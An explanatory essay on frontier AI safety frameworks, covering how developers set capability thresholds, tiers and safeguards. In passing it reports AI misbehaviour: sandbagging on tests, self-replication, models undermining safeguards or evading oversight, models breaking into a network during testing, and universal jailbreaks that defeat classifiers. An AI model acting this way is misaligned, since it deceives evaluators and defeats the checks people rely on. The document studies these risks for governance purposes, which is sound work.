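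A capability that falls short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm becomes a Research Category. OpenAI commits to studying how the harm might happen and to developing better tests. The 2025 list has five entries:

- carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use
- surviving, copying itself and gathering resources without human help
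- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI's tracked list only specifies which skills testers should measure, so a skill can be on it without OpenAI considering it harmful overall. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI calls the tracked categories "dual-use" and expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including work in those categories.

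A skill missing from the list may still be dangerous. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list partly because the essential information is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk on its own. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It removed persuasion because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle them through rules on use and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

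The objection is strongest against the second criterion. A company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure, so leaving unmeasurable skills off a list of thresholds makes sense. But the lack of a test doesn't make a harm less likely. Such skills need some other safeguard, and a research programme alone doesn't provide one.

The results also depend heavily on how the company defines severe harm. For its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI included risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The resulting list includes nuclear weapons and manipulation. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for manipulation because it regards its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Until it defines them, no test result can trigger stronger safeguards against manipulation.

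Once OpenAI has chosen a category, it uses a threat model to work out what a system would have to do, or help someone do, before severe harm became meaningfully more likely, and sets the thresholds there. In biology the thresholds depend on who gets help and what they could make with it, while in AI self-improvement they depend on how much the system accelerates research. Each category has two levels, High for capabilities that worsen existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that open new ones.

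The research categories have no thresholds of their own, but they can greatly affect these levels because a skill in one of them can make another skill more dangerous or harder to measure. For example, if a system has reached High or Critical in cybersecurity and can act for long periods without direction, OpenAI must also report on the danger that it could cause harm without any malicious user. If a system may be sandbagging, testers have to work around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its skill.

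### Is a threshold only a label with a number attached?

A sceptic could object that "harmful from level 3 upwards" sorts systems into two groups, just as "harmful" does. Someone also had to judge which skill to measure and where to set the threshold. OpenAI's five criteria support this part of the objection, since its thresholds exist only within categories that people chose.

But the number lets the rule treat levels 2 and 4 differently. In the worked example, the best any fixed label can achieve is −5, by requiring safeguards everywhere, while the threshold reaches −7. A threshold applies to each system's skill, so two flaw-finders can fall on different sides of it, and a new version of a system can cross it without anyone rewriting the rule. Others can also show that testers misjudged whether a system meets the threshold, for instance by getting a supposedly weak system to break into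 a well-defended network.

The sceptic is right when tests can't tell systems apart. OpenAI says it has used precautionary classification even without direct evidence that a model had reached a threshold. This is sensible for one model, but if a developer had to do it for every new model, safeguards would apply to all of them regardless of skill, and the threshold would work as a "harmful" label. In the worked example, that change loses two points because maintainers lose some access to the weak systems that were helping them.

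## Writing a threshold that can be tested

Testers can distinguish a weak system from a strong one only if the threshold describes something they can look for. "Dangerous at cybersecurity" is too vague to test. A developer can write a better threshold by starting from the harm and working back to the skills that would make it possible.

### From a threat model to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

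1. Choose a threat model.
2. List everything the attacker has to do, and estimate the chance of success at each point without AI.
3. Find the smallest set of abilities that would let the attacker succeed if an AI system supplied them.
4. Write down the actor, the harm, the amount of help and the baseline, which is what the actor could achieve without the system.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on the third step. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm.

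Suppose that, without AI, the gang that wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom has a 2% chance of finding a zero-day, a 10% chance of turning it into a working exploit, a 50% chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network, and an 80% chance of locking the records. These numbers are invented. Each assumes that the earlier stages worked, so the gang's overall chance of success is all four multiplied together, or 0.08%.

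Suppose the developer wants safeguards in place before such gangs succeed 5% of the time. A system that raises the chance of finding a flaw to 60% raises the gangs' overall success rate to 2.4%. One that raises the chance of writing the exploit to 70% raises it to 0.56%. Neither reaches 5%, but a system with both skills raises it to 16.8%. A system that made success certain in the last two stages would raise it only to 0.2%. So the smallest dangerous set of skills is finding flaws and writing exploits, and the developer would learn very little from testing how well a model locks files.

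Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same multiplication in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and point out that counting only one route understates the danger when an attacker can choose between several. For example, the gang might trick a hospital employee into handing over a password. If a system wrote messages so convincing that this worked 30% of the time, the gang would succeed 12% of the time without finding any flaw. The threshold then needs a second clause, joined to the first by "or". OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity has this form. A model meets it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

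Anterola and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Current models already help a lot with planning, which mostly requires information. Getting materials, preparing a weapon and releasing it depend more on equipment and hands-on skill. While those later stages remain hard, even excellent help with planning barely changes the overall chance of a successful attack. A threshold based on planning alone would therefore require safeguards too early. Anterola and colleagues consider the protection from these harder stages temporary, because automated laboratories and biological design tools are starting to make them easier.

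The choice of baseline in the fourth step can change the answer by itself. Suppose novices succeed at some task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% with AI models already on the market, and 25% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points against the first baseline and 5 against the second. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that a baseline updated every year can make each new model look like a small addition while the absolute danger keeps rising, and that a fixed baseline may stop reflecting what attackers can already get elsewhere. The Forum leaves the choice open. A fixed year seems better for deciding when a capability deserves attention, and a current baseline for estimating how much one more release would add.

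### What the line can be drawn on

A developer or regulator can draw a line on four different things. The hospital example shows how they differ.

| Line drawn on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training used more than 10^25 operations | Only loosely related to what the model can do |
| Capability | The model finds zero-days and writes exploits for them | Leaves out attackers' numbers and hospitals' defences |
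| Outcome | The model enables a novice gang to lock a hospital's records | Needs a realistic scenario, which is hard to define and test |
| Estimated risk | Release adds over $100 million a year to expected damage | Needs figures that nobody has measured well |

Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Anthropic (2026) proposed the same figure for deciding which developers a law should cover, along with a test of their revenue or research spending. It expects that a capability threshold may make sense later as training gets cheaper. Compute works well when the aim is only to identify companies worth examining, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. A small model trained mostly on virology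 could fall below the limit and still be more useful to someone making a biological weapon than a larger model trained on novels.

Capability and outcome thresholds are more alike than they appear in the table. Both require testing the model, but an outcome threshold also requires showing that the skill would be enough to cause a particular event. This makes it a better guide to harm, and it also gives people more to dispute once the results are in.

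### Working back from an acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a threshold should ideally be based on risk itself, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Other industries do this. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

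For AI, they recommend using a risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold, in three steps. First decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the paths from the AI system to the harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A simple version of the arithmetic is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a regulator will accept $100 million a year in extra expected damage from ransom attacks on hospitals. If 200 gangs would try each year and each success does $10 million of damage, ten successes reach the limit. If we ignore the rare attacks that would succeed anyway, the capability threshold should therefore be a 5% success rate, as in the example above. But if 2,000 gangs would try, it should be 0.5%, and either flaw-finding or exploit-writing alone would cross it.

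Nobody knows figures such as the number of gangs, and Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why risk from AI is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare by nature. Researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to pick low figures wherever the evidence allows. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that nobody directly estimates the total.

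They also note that choosing the limit involves a moral judgement about how to weigh lives against benefits. Regulators still disagree about this after decades. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual chance they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

They conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. This seems right even though the estimates are poor. Writing down a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring the risks from cyberattacks and weapons in the same units can reveal that one threshold is far stricter than the other. Estimating risk also forces companies to consider how likely a harm is, when they have mostly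 asked whether it is possible.

Anterola and colleagues tried the calculation for cybersecurity, using inputs they describe as illustrative. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and calculated that public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion in annual harm. The calculation ignores any help that AI gives to defenders. The starting estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result scales with it, so that uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly $14 billion to $136 billion. The whole range is far above the $1 billion they use as a reference point, so the uncertainty in the starting estimate doesn't change the answer for public access, though it does for access limited to vetted users. They didn't produce a figure for biological weapons because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare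 that there is nothing to check an estimate against.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for new kinds. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Individuals or groups | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars |
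| Starting skill | A basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| To do what | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Design and deploy a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds") |
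| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The first threshold describes the person fairly clearly but is vague about the rest. Anthropic does not define "significantly". It uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence, and deliberately doesn't adopt a legal definition. Under California's SB 53, harm is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet the law's definition but might not meet the policy's.

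Anthropic's earlier wording was more useful to a tester in one respect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the wording in May 2025 compared what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. A tester could recruit two groups on that basis. The current wording leaves the tester to choose the time, the budget and the comparison.

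The threshold also changed from covering help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon to covering help to create or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it. On a literal reading, a model that helped with production but not deployment would have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. The new wording fits the logic of multiplying the stages together, since an attacker has to complete all of them. It also means testers now need evidence about deployment, the stage where they have the least.

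The second threshold was too loose. Until May 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic accepted, in the safety documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.7, that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and it then rewrote the threshold, in its words, "to better track the threat model of concern".

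The new version depends on whether this team would still need to recruit one of those few hundred specialists, rather than on how much the model helps. The team and the model together must be able to complete the whole process, so the model can be weak at steps the team can manage alone. The policy lists design, verification, formulation and dissemination, and a team of capable PhDs may not need help with all of them. Help that the AI models of 2023 could already give doesn't count, because the baseline includes those models.

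This is much clearer than "significantly help", but it isn't much easier to test. No responsible tester will pay a team to build such a weapon, and very few of the specialists are available for comparison. Testers have to use harmless substitutes for separate parts of the work and then argue that success on those would carry over to building a real weapon. For both thresholds, Anthropic also recommends to the industry that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which brings back the unclear word "significantly".

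### How other developers word the lower line

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members had converged on nearly the same lower threshold for biology. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Members differ on the comparison, with OpenAI using the tools of 2021 and Amazon using other publicly available research or tools. Amazon also requires that a novice could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, so a single lucky success would not be enough.

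Every member describes the help as "significant", "meaningful", "material" or something similar, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's thresholds at 25% for quantitative definition, partly because Amazon plans to measure uplift in controlled trials but doesn't specify how much uplift would be "material".

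Google's threshold now focuses more on outcomes. In May 2025, it covered a model that could significantly assist an actor with few resources with scientific protocols, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the 2026 version, a model meets the threshold if it would help actors with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected harm, on a "severe" scale, in a set of "reference scenarios", compared with a world without generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

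Under Google's definition, this threshold should specify a minimal set of capabilities, but it doesn't specify any. The framework also doesn't describe the reference scenarios or quantify "severe". Google's testers may have both the scenarios and a figure. Outsiders can learn from the threshold what Google is worried about, but they couldn't use it to design a test or dispute Google's result.

### Precise lines and meaningful lines

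A developer can avoid these vague words by using a test score as the threshold. In 2024 Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, promised to introduce a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Anyone with access to the model could check that result in an afternoon. But the score is only an indirect measure of danger. A model that scored 60% could be hopeless at breaking into networks, while a specialised model could be very good at it and score only 40%.

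Anthropic also started with tests specified in advance, but dropped them in October 2024. According to its changelog, predefined tests may miss new risks or turn out to be stricter than the real threshold. Anthropic's most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then, it has required an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold, and its current policy still doesn't specify which tests will be used to decide this. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

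A score is more meaningful when the test resembles the threat. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring enhanced safeguards if a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even once, using no more than 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so it required none for the stronger model. The proposed threshold would have required enhanced safeguards for both models.

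Even this test doesn't measure whether a model could find its own way into the network, because every attempt starts from the same entry point. The paper also warns that results on a practice network are not estimates of success against real companies.

Biology has no equivalent yet. On a test of practical virology questions, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. These models would already have passed a threshold set at expert level, but trials covering more of the process have found that models help much less than these scores suggest. One such trial compares plans that people write with and without the model, and Anthropic treats a doubling of their scores as a warning sign. This trial resembles the threat more closely than the virology test does, but it is small, and outsiders can't repeat it.

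A developer can use both kinds of line. It can define the threshold by the harm and separately publish the tests it currently uses and the results that would count as crossing. When a test stops being useful, the developer replaces it and explains why, while the threshold stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum recommends relying on several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is sensible, but a developer with ten tests and no rule for combining them could rely on whichever ones support release, so it needs to write the rule down before it sees the results.

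### Rewriting a vague threshold

Suppose a company's draft policy contains this sentence:

> The model could significantly help criminals attack hospitals.

A tester would have to ask which criminals, what kind of attack, how much help and compared with what. With the gang as the threat model and the 5% figure from earlier, the company could write:

> Teams of three people with ordinary programming skills and no security training get two weeks, $10,000 and the model with its refusals removed. They lock the patient records on a practice hospital network at least 5 percentage points more often than similar teams using only tools available in 2023.

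The company can now work out how large a trial it needs. If 60 teams use the model and all of them fail, the true success rate is probably below 5%, since a rate of 5% would produce 60 failures in a row less than one time in twenty. Uplift can't be larger than the success rate, so the company needs comparison teams only if some teams with the model succeed. Because the baseline is fixed at 2023, the company can reuse the comparison results for later models as long as it keeps the same practice network.

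Sixty teams of three working for two weeks is nearly seven years of one person's time, which is too much to repeat for every new version of a model. A first test that takes less work is to let the model attack the practice network by itself 60 times. If it succeeds in a good share of those attempts, a team that has the model could do the same just by running it, and the company can treat the threshold as crossed. If it fails every time, the company learns less, because a person might supply the one step the model couldn't manage.

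## How many tiers to have and what each one requires

The hospital threshold divides models into those that need safeguards and those that don't, so a model that raises the teams' success rate by 6 percentage points gets the same safeguards as one that raises it by 60. A second, higher threshold would let the developer require stricter safeguards for the 60-point model, but the developer would then have another threshold to test for and argue about.

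### What another tier is worth

The two most dangerous levels of flaw-finding are level 3, where the system writes exploits with a person's help, and level 4, where it attacks well-defended networks by itself. Suppose the developer can choose light safeguards, which means vetting users and monitoring for attacks, or heavy ones, which limit the system to a few trusted organisations. The numbers below are invented and use a new scale. Each total adds the harm that gets past the safeguards to the benefit that honest users lose, so lower is better.

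| System | Light safeguards | Heavy safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 1 harm + 1 lost benefit = 2 | 0 harm + 3 lost benefit = 3 |
| Level 4 | 6 harm + 1 lost benefit = 7 | 1 harm + 3 lost benefit = 4 |

With a single tier, both systems get the same safeguards, and the total is 9 if those are light and 7 if they are heavy. With two tiers, the level 3 system gets light safeguards and the level 4 system gets heavy ones, for a total of 6.

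So a second tier is one point better than heavy safeguards for everything, but only if the tests work. If testers mistake the level 4 system for a level 3 one, it gets light safeguards and the total rises by three points. A developer whose testers would make that mistake more than one time in three should keep a single tier with heavy safeguards. A third tier is usually less likely to help, because the closer together two levels are, the less a developer gains by treating them differently and the more often testers will confuse them.

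A lower tier also gives a company practice before its mistakes can become catastrophic. OpenAI designed its High tier for AI self-improvement mainly for this purpose. A model reaches that tier when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only safeguard required is tighter security. OpenAI says the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level take a long time to build, so it wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

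There is some evidence that practice helps. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and reports strengthening its safeguards with each launch since. On its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, and Astra, the first model at the Critical level, refused 91.5%. OpenAI would probably have made some of that progress without a High tier, but the tier required it to have safeguards in place months before it needed the strongest ones.

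Having more tiers creates more thresholds to dispute. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that its models would speed up AI research too much for people to manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but disagrees about an early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

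A tier also has to change what somebody does. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, and the second dropped "low" and "medium" because the company had not used them in its safety work.

### Three designs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each built a ladder of tiers, on different principles.

| | Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Google, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
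| Tiers | AI Safety Levels 2 and 3, with higher levels mostly undefined | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| What the lower tier requires | A basic set of safeguards | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | An assessment of the remaining risk, and safeguards in proportion |
| What the higher tier requires | Stricter safeguards against misuse and theft | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | The same as the lower tier, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |
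| Main weakness | One number covers unrelated skills | The top tier started out empty | Nobody outside can tell the two grades of harm apart |

American laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for those such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on this scheme. Each ASL was a set of safeguards, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next set. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what stronger models could do. It activated ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025.

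A laboratory can use a single biosafety level because the same sealed room protects against most of what a microbe can do. A single level suits AI models less well, and Anthropic came to think that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. A model may be strong in biology and weak at AI research. The safeguards also differ, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code.

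Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, matches each threshold to its own mitigations instead of using a ladder of tiers. According to GovAI, the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current models, while the new one does so for only one, because Anthropic now considers longer-range specifications "overly rigid". Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for one package of protections, which it still promises for any model that crosses its weapons thresholds.

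OpenAI's two tiers differ in when safeguards are due. At High, the company must protect against misuse before it releases a model. In cybersecurity, it must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At Critical, safeguards are due during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The earlier deadline makes sense because a thief could steal an unreleased model, and a model that can break into well-defended networks could break into one during a test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

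But the 2025 framework never specified those Critical safeguards. It commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not yet done so on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stronger security it was building in the meantime, at "great cost" and with delays to its research.

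A requirement to stop is the easiest to check, but it gives the company a reason not to admit that a model has reached the tier. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### "Significant" and "severe" harm

Google added its lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, in April 2026. It marks the point where a model could pose a risk of significant harm. A Critical Capability Level marks the same point for severe harm. A Tracked level is a separate threshold, unlike an alert threshold, which only signals that a Critical level may be near. There are two Tracked levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to get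 around basic oversight and work out relevant facts about the setting in which people use it.

When a model reaches either tier, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. For Critical levels, it also makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe in a given use. Google recommends a security level for each Critical threshold, using RAND's scale for how well a company guards its model weights. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level "2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

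*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, describes the new tier as a welcome change because Google will now manage some risks before they become severe. But the analysis points out that the two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice. The framework's new glossary defines neither word, even though whether Google has to write a safety case depends on which one applies.

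Google could fix part of this by defining "severe" as thousands of casualties and "significant" as more than 50 deaths, the two standards OpenAI uses for severe harm. Testing for the difference would still be hard. If a model helps someone make a poison, the number of victims depends heavily on how much the person can produce and how they spread it, and the model's answers may be nearly the same for 60 deaths as for 6,000. A company that can't separate the two cases by testing would do better to merge the tiers under the stricter requirements.

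The stealth threshold is even vaguer. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. The same analysis calls this arguably the most important of the Tracked levels to get right, and notes that Google doesn't make clear which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

Google and OpenAI also differ on what they require before release. Google's Critical level for cyberattacks requires only adequate security for the weights during further development, with safeguards against misuse due before the model goes to people outside the company. The stealth threshold partly fills this gap by requiring Google to assess risky internal uses too. OpenAI requires the full set of safeguards for a model at its Critical level while the model is still in training.

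### How much risk may remain

A tier determines when safeguards are required, but developers also need a way to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum uses two thresholds for this. The enabling threshold concerns what a model could help people do, and the acceptable threshold concerns how much risk may remain. In the test-network example, the developer would compare the unrestricted system's uplift of 30 per hundred with its enabling threshold and the remaining uplift of 3 with its acceptable threshold.

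The companies have put far more work into defining capability thresholds than into defining which safeguards are sufficient once a model crosses one. Google requires safeguards to bring the risk down to "an acceptable level", and OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" it, but neither gives a figure. A developer can therefore find that a model has crossed a carefully worded threshold and have only its own judgement to rely on when deciding whether to stop adding safeguards.

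The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Each signatory defines its own tiers for each risk and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory can use other criteria. At least one tier must lie ahead of the signatory's current model, and the signatory must estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. These two rules oblige companies to plan one step in advance, which is about as far as Anthropic now thinks is useful.

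Because signatories write their own tiers, two companies can put equally capable models in different ones. A single company can also have two sets. OpenAI (2026) has tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework but still bases its own decisions on its High and Critical levels. Staff then have to classify each model under two sets of tiers that define harm differently. The analysis of Google's framework finds such a split unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep one document.

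### A list of controls or an argument for safety

A tier can require the developer to apply a list of controls, such as running a filter on every conversation, or to argue that it has achieved a result, such as preventing criminals from getting substantial help from the model.

ASL-3 is mostly a list of safeguards. To prevent misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Stronger classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards, and some users are exempt from the blocking. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past the defences. To protect the model's weights, it lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, and physical security keys. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the report of the same name,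 notes that these controls are meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

An auditor can check such a list in a few days, but a company can complete it without stopping an attacker. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of dangerous questions, and someone needs answers to ten of them to build a weapon. If each attempt were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be one in 10 billion. But a person who finds a jailbreak that works every time gets all ten. Anthropic says it worries most about these "universal jailbreaks", which get accurate answers to most questions in a field. The list item "classifier, 90% effective" is the same in both cases, and distinguishing them requires an argument about how attackers behave.

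Lists also go out of date. Google uses RAND's security levels as goals without committing to the specific measures RAND lists under each one. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards but warns that they are not a definitive checklist. For each way a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure their effectiveness, and set a score each one has to reach. A group of senior staff then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that this standard is "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. That seems fair, because although the scores make each safeguard easier to check, nobody outside the company knows what total would have stopped a release.

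Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of a full argument. Its case on misalignment, where models act against their developers' intentions, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch many of the remaining dangerous actions. Several claims have their own supporting claims, one of which rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave.

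Laying the argument out like this lets a reader challenge one claim at a time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A checklist couldn't have produced that finding about why the risk was low. The finding is useful because it implies that this reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve.

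### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic moved from required sets of safeguards towards arguments. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which include the "strong argument" about catastrophic harm.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its uncertainty about whether models had crossed its thresholds made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI for safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. RAND describes its top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

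The new policy moves toward arguments less than this suggests. GovAI points out that Anthropic recommends the strong argument without committing to make one itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It has dropped that promise. Its firmest remaining commitment is to keep at least the ASL-3 protections, which are a list rather than an argument. The arguments now appear in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Its plans for better safeguards are in a public roadmap of goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

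GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They dislike that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, because this makes it more likely to release a model that is too dangerous. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. On balance, they prefer honesty about these limits to promises that a company won't keep. They also like that the Risk Reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and that Anthropic will try to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable.

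Their main remaining complaint supports the strongest objection to requiring arguments, which is that the requirement is hard to enforce. If a policy requires a classifier on every conversation, a single conversation without one proves a breach. If it requires a strong argument, the company can nearly always produce some argument, and someone has to decide whether it is strong. Anthropic mostly makes that decision itself, and it also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only for exceptionally capable models whose reports were heavily redacted. Anthropic loosened this condition in April 2026 by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, ask for a review. METR's reviewers had read the August report on misalignment under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing and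 the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic's account of its old policy also supports keeping some lists of requirements. The first success Anthropic claims for that policy is that the ASL-3 requirements pushed the company to build better classifiers. Those requirements were specific and attached to a threshold, and staff knew that a launch depended on meeting them. A goal in a roadmap puts less pressure on a company in a hurry.

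A short list of requirements and a safety argument work better together. The list sets the minimum for each tier, and the argument explains why that minimum is enough for a particular model and its users. GovAI also suggests commitments that would be easy to adopt and check, such as requiring the board to approve any release above a certain capability level. None of this helps if the safeguards the argument relies on aren't switched on.

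### When the safeguard is missing

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on a large part of its traffic, which came from the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for training. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that ASL-3 is designed to stop. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking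 and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer saw a warning.

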